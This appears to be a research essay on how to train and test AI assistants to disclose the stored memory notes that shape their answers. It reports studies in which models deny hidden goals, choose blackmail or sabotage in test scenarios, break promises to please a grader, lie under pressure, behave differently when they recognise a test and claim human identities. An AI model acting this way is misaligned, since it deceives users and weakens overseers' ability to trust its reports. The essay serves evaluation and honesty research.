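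Confessions would work best for memory as a private report. After planning the trip, the model would list the notes in its context, identify those that affected the plan and mark any it was unsure about. When OpenAI trained confessions, it had no definite records of whether the model had complied, but a memory system has an exact record of the notes it supplied. The provider could check the model's list against that record, and test which notes affected the plan by generating it several times with and without each one. It could then show Ruth the checked report under the answer.

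### Teaching a model to admit errors when asked

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can also make a model's ordinary answers more honest. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the assistant answered a factual question, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied truthfully. Half of the first answers were correct and the rest deliberately false.

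The researchers then gave the model hidden goals in its system prompt and told it to keep them strictly confidential. One was to book flights only with American Airlines, even at much higher prices, and another was to share the user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. When questioned directly, the untrained model always denied having such a goal, while the trained model almost always admitted it. When it had no hidden goal, the trained model wrongly claimed one at most 1% of the time.

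This is close to asking an assistant about a preloaded profile, because in both cases the information is in the system prompt. It suggests that training could prevent many false denials, even where an instruction encourages them. Li and colleagues got the best results when they started with a multiple-choice question, while more open questions produced more denials and refusals. "Did you use a saved note?" may therefore work better than "What do you know about me?" The training also made the model disclose confidential instructions, so a provider would have to teach it what it may keep confidential.

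In 2026 Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that their version of the trained model gave wrong answers to 48% of the factual questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly, because the method teaches a model to give false answers as well as to admit them. Using the model's own mistakes as the false answers reduced the error rate to 11%, but the honesty then transferred poorly to other tasks. They conclude that the original method is suitable for auditing a model but not for preparing one for release. Applying the original method to memory would mean training an assistant to deny having notes half the time so that it could admit them later.

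Two other methods put the honest reporter in extra weights added to the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a small set that is switched off while the model does its normal work, so training the reporter cannot damage ordinary answers. The method in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) revealed trained behaviours in 66% of prompts on average, compared with 39% for a rival method. Either could help a provider check a model before release, though neither would make the assistant that talks to Ruth more forthcoming.

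General honesty training doesn't reliably improve every related skill. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models that withhold politically censored facts. Honesty training made one model slightly better at recognizing its own false answers but did not help another. A provider would therefore need training examples about memory.

### A training set for memory disclosure

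The examples could use invented people, so that nobody's real notes enter the training data. For each conversation, the designers would record which notes are in storage and which ones the model can see:

| Stored item | Can the model see it? | What Ruth does | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gets migraines" | Yes | Asks for a train, unaware of the note | Choose a later train and say why |
| "Gets migraines" | Yes | Asks again after an earlier explanation | Choose the train without repeating the reason |
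| "Prefers metric units" | Yes | Asks for a recipe | Use metric units without comment |
| "Gets migraines" | Yes | Asks whether the choice is based on something about her | Yes, and give the source |
| "Gets migraines" | No | Asks whether there is a note about her health | "I can't see one, but one may exist" |
| None | No | Asks the same question | The same answer |

The last two rows show how a grader could accidentally teach the model to guess. If the grader checked replies only against the database, it would reward "yes" in the fifth row and "no" in the sixth, although the model has the same information in both. The grader should check replies against what the model could see. If the model has a search tool, it should search before answering. Other examples should cover claims about what the assistant has saved.

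The reward also has to balance different errors. Suppose the model loses 1 point for a needless announcement, 4 for a harmful silence and 20 for a false denial. If *m* is the chance that a situation calls for speaking, the model loses an average of 1 − *m* points by speaking and 4*m* points by staying silent, so it does better by speaking when *m* is above 1/5. Raising the penalty for needless announcements to 4 would move that threshold to 1/2.

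A false denial needs no such balance, because it is never the right answer to a sincere question. Its penalty should exceed anything the model could gain elsewhere in the reward. If the grader catches only half of false denials, the 20-point penalty averages 10 points per denial, which is still a strong deterrent if a pleasing answer can add at most 2.

The mix of examples is harder to get right, because a model may learn to do the same thing in every situation. If 10 of 100 conversations call for speaking, which is a realistic mix, a model loses 40 points by always staying silent and 90 by always announcing, so training favours silence. If 50 do, it loses 200 points by staying silent and only 50 by announcing, so training favours announcement.

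Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it trained Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification if a request was unclear. Each training example was sensible, but the model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers warn that too many examples of the form "if X then Y" can teach a model to always do Y. They now have a language model search the training data for overused patterns and count them. In training data about memory, such a search might find too many answers that begin "As you mentioned before".

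*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a two-sided reward that failed. The experiment trained a small open model to write recipes without five ingredients, including garlic and butter. One version rewarded the model for leaving them out when asked what it would cook with, and for including them when asked what a chef would use. Whenever one behaviour improved, the other got worse, and the final model included the banned ingredients almost everywhere. A larger model might learn the distinction, but a reward for both disclosure and discretion could fail in the same way. Providers should therefore track needless announcements and harmful silences separately during training, because averaging them could hide the failure.

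Agarwal also found that simpler training made the model avoid the ingredients in about 90% of dishes but made it worse at naming what it was avoiding. The untrained model named an average of 0.48 of the five ingredients, compared with 0.16 after fine-tuning and 0.07 after reinforcement learning. Adding 20 examples of the model describing its own rule did not help. A model trained to keep health out of its answers might also become worse at telling Ruth that it does so.

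Training one more model on deliberately wrong labels would be a useful control. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports an experiment in which training changed a model's behaviour by the same amount whether the labels were true or false. If a memory-trained model improved as much with wrong labels as with correct ones, it would not have learned when to disclose.

### Examples of good behaviour, or reasons for it

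No set of examples can cover every kind of note and every situation in which someone might be reading over Ruth's shoulder. Anthropic has tested whether explaining the reasons for good behaviour helps a model handle unfamiliar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well in similar scenarios reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%.

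A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well on those scenarios and better on a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles and showing examples together works best. In a training set for memory, the first row of the table would then include the explanation that Ruth may have forgotten the remark and can correct the note only if she knows it affected the train.

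Explaining the reasons for a rule may also stop a model from misusing it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of rules before showing them examples of good behaviour. On one model, the two steps together reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5%. With rules alone, that model reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules lowered this to 12%, while explaining the values behind the rules lowered it to 2%. OpenAI's Model Spec warns against mentioning context merely because it is available, and this rule seems open to similar misuse. A model that learned only the rule might treat it as permission to hide a note. It would have less reason to do so if it also learned that the rule is meant to spare users irrelevant or embarrassing remarks.

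The evidence for training on documents is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well. The effect largely disappeared after reasoning training and in tests unlike the documents. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that their improvements survived later reinforcement learning. The documents may explain the different results, since OpenAI's were stories about AI safety scenarios, while Anthropic's included explanations of the principles Claude should follow. Neither company tested memory disclosure.

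Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model learned facts about itself better from documents than from example chats. They suspect that a model trained on chats full of unfamiliar facts may learn to make things up when someone asks about the subject. A provider should therefore not rely on example chats to teach the model how its memory works.

### What satisfaction ratings could teach

Providers also train models on users' ratings, and those ratings could undo a model's training to disclose. Ruth notices right away that she has to spend a few seconds reading why the assistant chose an afternoon train. If the assistant says nothing, she may never learn that a morning train would have suited her better, in which case the worse choice doesn't affect her rating. A model trained only on such ratings could learn to stay silent even when speaking would help her.

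The reverse is possible too. If users enjoy being remembered, ratings could teach a model to mention their pets and holidays in every answer.

The evidence on which is more likely is indirect. Axios noted that mentions of past conversations can be unsettling, but the ChatGPT users in *AI Never Forgets* and the users Mistral consulted wanted memory to be more visible. The participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. If ratings of answers followed the same pattern, an assistant trained on them would learn to mention harmless notes and hide sensitive ones. None of these sources compared ratings of the same answer with and without a reminder, which a provider could easily do.

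Research on other behaviour shows that the risk is real. ML Safety Newsletter describes a study of Claude conversations in which a model trained on user feedback often gave high scores to chats that weakened users' control over their own decisions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers trained a model to believe that its grader valued finishing a task above honesty. In 87% of cases, the model then broke an explicit promise not to use a restricted tool. An assistant trained to believe that its grader valued a pleasant conversation might likewise answer a question about its notes dishonestly.

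A provider can reduce this pressure by adopting OpenAI's separation. It could remove the sentence about memory before asking people to rate an answer, and have a different grader judge whether the sentence was accurate and necessary. Raters could not then penalize the assistant for mentioning Ruth's migraines. They also could not report that the sentence was tactless, so the second grader would have to judge its wording too.

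## How to test whether an assistant volunteers what it holds

A provider that has trained an assistant to mention Ruth's migraines when they matter needs to test whether the training worked. No published benchmark seems to measure whether an assistant volunteers what it has stored, but existing ones offer useful methods for building such a test. They cover related abilities, such as remembering facts, staying honest under pressure and admitting to being an AI. A benchmark from November 2026 tests whether an assistant can report what it has stored, but only after the user asks.

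### What memory benchmarks reward

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark of simulated conversations with ten invented professionals. The longest histories cover three months and average almost 2,000 conversations per user. During that time the users change their tastes, finish tasks and withdraw information. The assistant then has to recall facts, reason from them or recommend something.

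Many memory benchmarks check only whether an answer contains the right facts. Memora also deducts marks for outdated ones. The score for a question is

max(0, *P* − *w* × (1 − *A*)),

where *P* is the share of the required facts that the answer includes, *A* is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and *w* is the share of all the facts on the marking list that are outdated. Suppose the list has three current facts and one outdated one. An answer that includes all four scores 1 − 0.25 × 1, or 0.75.

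The three tasks are worth 300 points in total. Memory systems lost an average of 18 points for using outdated facts on one-week histories and 29.5 on three-month histories. But Memora gives no credit for telling the user about a memory, so an assistant that silently uses Ruth's current preference gets full marks, as it would in OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's memory.

### Lies, but not omissions

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test whether models contradict what they otherwise treat as true. In each of 1,500 examples, they give the model a reason to say something false, for instance while drafting a press statement. They also ask about the same fact separately in neutral terms, and count a lie if the two answers conflict. A merely mistaken model will give the same wrong answer both times, so this method distinguishes dishonesty from ignorance.

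The rate of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Larger models had more factual knowledge but did not lie less often. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the method now matters more than the scores.

One of MASK's six kinds of example resembles a preloaded profile. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the system prompt in these examples privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. If an assistant had Ruth's profile in its system prompt and denied having it, a test of this kind could catch the lie. But Ren and colleagues deliberately left out deception by omission, so MASK would not penalize an assistant that chose the afternoon train and never gave the reason.

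### Admitting to being an AI

Tests of whether a model admits to being an AI come closer to measuring what an assistant volunteers, because some let the model raise the subject itself. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 openly available models the role of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or business owner, then asked how they had acquired their knowledge. They acknowledged being AIs in 36.2% of their replies, compared with 99.8% when they had no such role, and some described years at medical school.

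Diep then changed the neurosurgeon's instructions. Telling the model to always prioritize honesty raised disclosure from 22.7% to only 26.2%, while adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. A provider might similarly get better results from a sentence about memory than from a general appeal to honesty.

For *RealityTest* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked 784 people what they would say if they were unsure whether they were talking to a human or a machine. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies were direct questions about this. Other people asked whether the speaker was married, or suggested a video call. The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models, whose disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did.

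Researchers have sorted models' replies to questions about AI identity into admissions, evasions and claims to be human. A test of whether an assistant discloses what it holds about a user needs the same distinction, as well as rules for what counts as a sincere question. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) sets out the desired reply for each type of question about AI identity, so that role-play can continue and users can still find out whether they are talking to an AI.

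Memory is harder to test than AI identity in one respect. Every model in these studies is an AI, so the true answer never changes and a model could learn it as a single sentence. But whether an assistant has a note about a user's migraines depends on the account and on what the software retrieved.

### The closest test so far

In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested whether users can find out what a memory system holds by asking it. They knew of no earlier benchmark that did so. In each of 320 scenarios, they loaded notes into the system and had a user ask what it remembered about a topic. In 40 of these, the system held nothing on the topic. A language model then judged whether the reply was complete, gave the right sources, distinguished current facts from outdated ones, and avoided invented or unrelated details.

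| Memory system | Average score | Scenarios with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Recent history, kept word for word | 84% | 58% |
| MilaMem | 83% | 52% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 82% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 81% | 49% |
| Letta | 66% | 35% |
| No memory | 35% | 16% |

Even the best system gave a flawed account in about four scenarios out of ten. The systems were particularly weak at attributing facts to the right source. The word-for-word history got full marks on the attribution checks 57% of the time, and Letta did so 1% of the time.

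The system in the bottom row had no memory but still earned 35%, mostly by correctly reporting that it had nothing and by not revealing unrelated notes. An assistant can therefore do fairly well by saying very little if a test combines marks for speaking with marks for restraint.

Goel and colleagues ran each system once and did not check their judge against human ratings, so small differences in the table mean little. They also think a memory system should ask before saving or using a note if the user's settings require it, but they don't test this. In all 320 scenarios, the user brings up memory first.

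### Accounts with known contents

A test of proactive disclosure could start with three versions of Ruth's account. The first contains the note "Ruth gets migraines; mornings are hard". The second is the same but without the note, and the third has no memory. Other sets of accounts would contain guesses, outdated facts, notes about colleagues, and suggestions by the assistant that the software saved as if they were Ruth's wishes.

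Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, show why careful matching is worthwhile. They built pairs of long histories that differed only in whether the user accepted or ignored a proposal from the assistant, such as an offer to decline all future sales pitches. When a pitch arrived weeks later, the assistant should have declined it if the user had accepted the offer, and checked with the user if they had ignored it. The assistant passed a pair only if it got both cases right, so one that always acted or always asked scored zero. The best combination of model and memory system passed 23% of the pairs.

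Chen and colleagues recorded what each system had stored, what it retrieved and what the agent then did. People testing disclosure need the same three records. If the assistant never mentions a user's migraines, they can see whether the software failed to save the note, the search missed it, or the model had it and did not mention it.

The notes also need to be hard to guess. Jarin and colleagues used unusual details for this reason, but a profile full of oddities could look artificial to the model. Testers could instead assign two common conditions, migraines to half of the accounts and hay fever to the other half. The accounts without memory then show how often the model guesses each condition.

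### Did the note change the answer?

Testers next make a request that the note might affect, and repeat it because a model's answers vary. In a hypothetical test, they ask for a train 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. The assistant suggests an afternoon train in 18 runs with the note and 7 without it. The difference is 55 percentage points, but with so few runs the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80 points.

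About 7 of the 18 afternoon suggestions would probably have been the same without the note, and the testers can't tell which ones. They can count all 18 as shaped by memory, since the note seems to account for most of them, but they should also publish the figure for the runs without the note.

The comparison also reveals false explanations, which resemble the false alarms in OpenAI's confessions. If the assistant recommends a hotel equally often with and without the note, it should not tell Ruth that it chose the hotel because of her migraines.

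### Three chances to speak

The tester first checks whether the assistant discloses what it holds about the user in its answer, without being asked. If it doesn't, the tester asks an indirect question, such as "Why the afternoon?" If the assistant still doesn't disclose it, the tester asks a direct question, such as "Did you use anything you've saved about me?"

Testers should ask each question in its own copy of the conversation, because an answer to the first would give away the answer to the second. They should also restore the account each time. In another part of *HEAMS*, the software saved the test questions and replies, so early questions could change the memory used to answer later ones.

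The questions should come from people, because in *RealityTest*, questions written by a model were much less varied than those people asked. Wording also matters when the subject is memory. Jarin and colleagues found that asking a product generally what it remembered revealed 19 percentage points fewer of the planted attributes than asking about each one.

For each reply, the testers record whether the assistant disclosed the note, named the right source, declined to answer, evaded the question or denied having a note. The accounts without memory show whether the assistant invents notes. Some memory benchmarks hardly test for this. *MemArena* (2026) points out that only 30 of the 500 questions in LongMemEval, a widely used benchmark, require a model to admit that it has no answer. A model that never did so could still score 94%. *MemArena* balances answerable and unanswerable questions.

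Testers also need accounts in which the note exists but the software has not retrieved it, so that the assistant would be wrong to flatly deny having it.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Testers collect 200 answers in which the assistant used a remembered fact. In 80, the fact is material, as when it leads the assistant to suggest a later train that makes Ruth miss the opening of the fair. In the other 120, it is routine, as when a recipe uses metric units because she once asked for them.

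| | Assistant mentions memory | Assistant stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material fact | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Routine fact | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

These results give three measures:

- *Material cases disclosed:* 60 of 80, or 75%.
- *Disclosures warranted:* 60 of 100, or 60%.
- *Routine cases interrupted:* 40 of 120, or 33%.

If a test reported only how often an assistant disclosed its memory in material cases, an assistant that mentioned memory every time would score 100%, even though it would also interrupt every routine case.

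The second measure depends on the mix of cases in the test. In everyday use, perhaps only 5% of the answers that memory shapes involve a material fact, or 100 in every 2,000. With the same habits, the assistant would make disclosures in 75 of those 100 answers and in 633 of the 1,900 routine ones. Only 11% of its disclosures would be warranted, and Ruth would read about eight needless explanations for every useful one.

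Combining the measures into one score requires deciding how much worse a harmful silence is than a needless remark. The earlier example of a training reward deducted 4 points for a harmful silence and 1 for a needless remark. With those penalties, the assistant in the table would lose 20 × 4 + 40 × 1 = 120 points, the same as one that always speaks. If the penalty for a harmful silence were 2 points, the assistant in the table would lose 80 and do better than the one that always speaks. If the penalty were 10, it would lose 240 and do worse. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026), a study of when assistants should check a memory with the user, recommends working with the people affected to set the penalty for such interventions.

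Matched pairs avoid some of this difficulty. In one conversation, Ruth has never heard why the assistant prefers afternoon trains. In the other, the assistant explained this to her last week. It passes the pair only if it volunteers the reason in the first conversation and not in the second, so an assistant that always or never volunteers it scores zero. An assistant that volunteered the reason in 75% of the first conversations and 33% of the second would pass about half of the pairs, if its behaviour in each conversation were independent of its behaviour in the other.

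### False denials on their own line

A false denial is wrong whether the fact is material or routine, so it needs a separate measure. Suppose the testers ask the direct question in a new copy of each of the 200 conversations. The assistant acknowledges using memory in 180, evades the question in 12 and says no in 8, so it gives Ruth a false answer 4% of the time. Reporting only an overall honesty score of 96% would conceal these false denials, which are the most serious fault in the results.

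The records of the model's context show that in three of the eight cases, the software had removed the note before the question arrived, so the model made an honest mistake. The provider would fix these by changing the software. In the other five, the model could still read the note, so the provider would change the training or the instructions.

An assistant could avoid every false denial by always answering yes, so the testers put the same question to 100 accounts with no memory. If the assistant claims to have used a saved note in six of them, its rate of invented records is 6%.

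A language model can sort most of the replies, but a person should read every apparent denial. If the automated judge mistook 3% of the other 192 replies for denials, it would add about six false positives to the eight real denials. Errors of that size are realistic, since Ren and colleagues found in a check that their automated verdicts agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

### Who decides what is material

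The example assumed that someone had already sorted the answers into material and routine, and that person's choices can considerably change the result. If the provider's staff relabelled as routine 10 of the 20 material cases in which the assistant stayed silent, the share of material cases disclosed would rise from 75% to 86% without any change in the assistant's behaviour.

A written rubric only partly helps. *LH-Deception* (2025) gives a language-model judge a definition of concealment that covers strategically omitting or understating known, material information, but the judge still has to decide what is material to a particular user. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) labels its test tasks in advance by whether they need preferences, private information or both, and by whether the user has consented to the use of private information. Those labels are easier to agree on, but they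 don't cover whether the user should be told that the information was used. An assistant might need to know about Ruth's migraines to plan a good trip, and she might have agreed to that use, yet she could still want to know that it chose her train because of them.

Testers could measure materiality more directly with an experiment that shows the assistant's explanation to only half of a group of volunteers. Suppose 30 out of 100 volunteers switch to the morning train after reading why the assistant chose the afternoon, and 10 out of 100 switch without reading it. The explanation then changed the decision for about 20 people in 100. This falls well short of the definition of a material fact, which is one that would probably change a decision, but those 20 people might each have lost an hour without it. Testers could reasonably set a lower threshold when more is at stake.

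Volunteers planning an imaginary trip have no migraines and no fair to miss, so they may care less than Ruth would. Some facts, like the correct but unwelcome inferences in Monteiro and colleagues' study, also matter to people without changing what they do. Asking real users to judge notes about themselves, in private, would capture more of what matters to them.

Whatever the method, several people should label each case before anyone sees the assistant's answers. If they disagree about a case, the testers can report it separately. The provider can take part in the labelling but should not control it, since it benefits when the assistant's silence is labelled routine.

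### When the model notices the test

A model may disclose more when it recognizes a test than it does with Ruth. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts with placeholder names such as "ABC Company" or "John Doe", because a model might infer from them that its answer would not really deceive anyone. A long series of questions about stored facts could also make a test recognizable. The unprompted part of the test is less likely to be recognized than the direct questions, because a request for a train looks like any other request.

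The testers can use each account for ordinary tasks over several weeks and place the important requests among them. They can also run an obvious version of the test and a disguised one. If the assistant discloses 90% of material cases in the obvious version and 60% in the disguised one, the lower figure better indicates how it treats Ruth, and the gap is also a reason for concern. A provider could compare both rates with real use by having software count how often answers mention a health note that was in the model's context.

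Even when an assistant doesn't detect that it is being tested, the results can mislead if the test uses different instructions from the product. In *RealityTest*, Claude Opus 4.6 admitted to being an AI in almost 90% of replies when it had no assigned role. With a one-sentence instruction never to say so, the figure fell below 5%. Testing a model without the provider's system prompt therefore gives little assurance about the assistant Ruth uses.

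### Why outsiders need the stored records

A provider can run all of these tests itself, but it has an interest in the result. Outsiders face practical obstacles. Jarin and colleagues needed about 400 hours to examine five products. The companies' programming interfaces do not include long-term memory, so the researchers had to automate the ordinary websites and sign in by hand to get past security checks. They dropped Grok because its bot defences made automation unreliable, and Le Chat because a free account allowed only about 25 messages a day.

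The researchers could still only infer from the replies what most of the products had stored. Copilot, for example, denied having a user's birth date, then gave it when asked in different words. The second answer showed that the first was false, but the researchers could not see whether the date had been in the model's context at the time of the denial. If Copilot had never given the date, they could not have known that its denial was false.

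Claims about deletion raise the same problem. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and memories from their accounts and waited 48 hours. In one set of tests after that, ChatGPT still gave the planted detail in reply to 27% of direct questions, while Gemini never did. The replies alone can't show where ChatGPT found the information or whether it would have disappeared a week later.

Outsiders running the full test need to see every record in the account and the exact text the software placed in the model's context for each answer. They also need to be able to remove one note and repeat the request. Switching off all memory is a poor substitute for removing one note, because it also removes Ruth's home town, her budget and everything else that might have affected the choice of train.

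This access need not expose private conversations, because the accounts would belong to invented people. If the model's context contains confidential instructions, providers could mask them before handing over the records, as long as an independent reviewer confirmed that the masked text contained nothing about memory.

A greater risk is that a provider treats the test accounts differently once it knows which they are. Testers could open ordinary accounts, ask all their questions, and only then identify themselves and request the records. But the provider would have to keep the context behind every user's answers for at least a few weeks, which would create another log that users ought to know about. It would be less intrusive to let any user switch on such a log for her own account. Testers could then use it without standing out, and Ruth could use it to see why the assistant chose her train.
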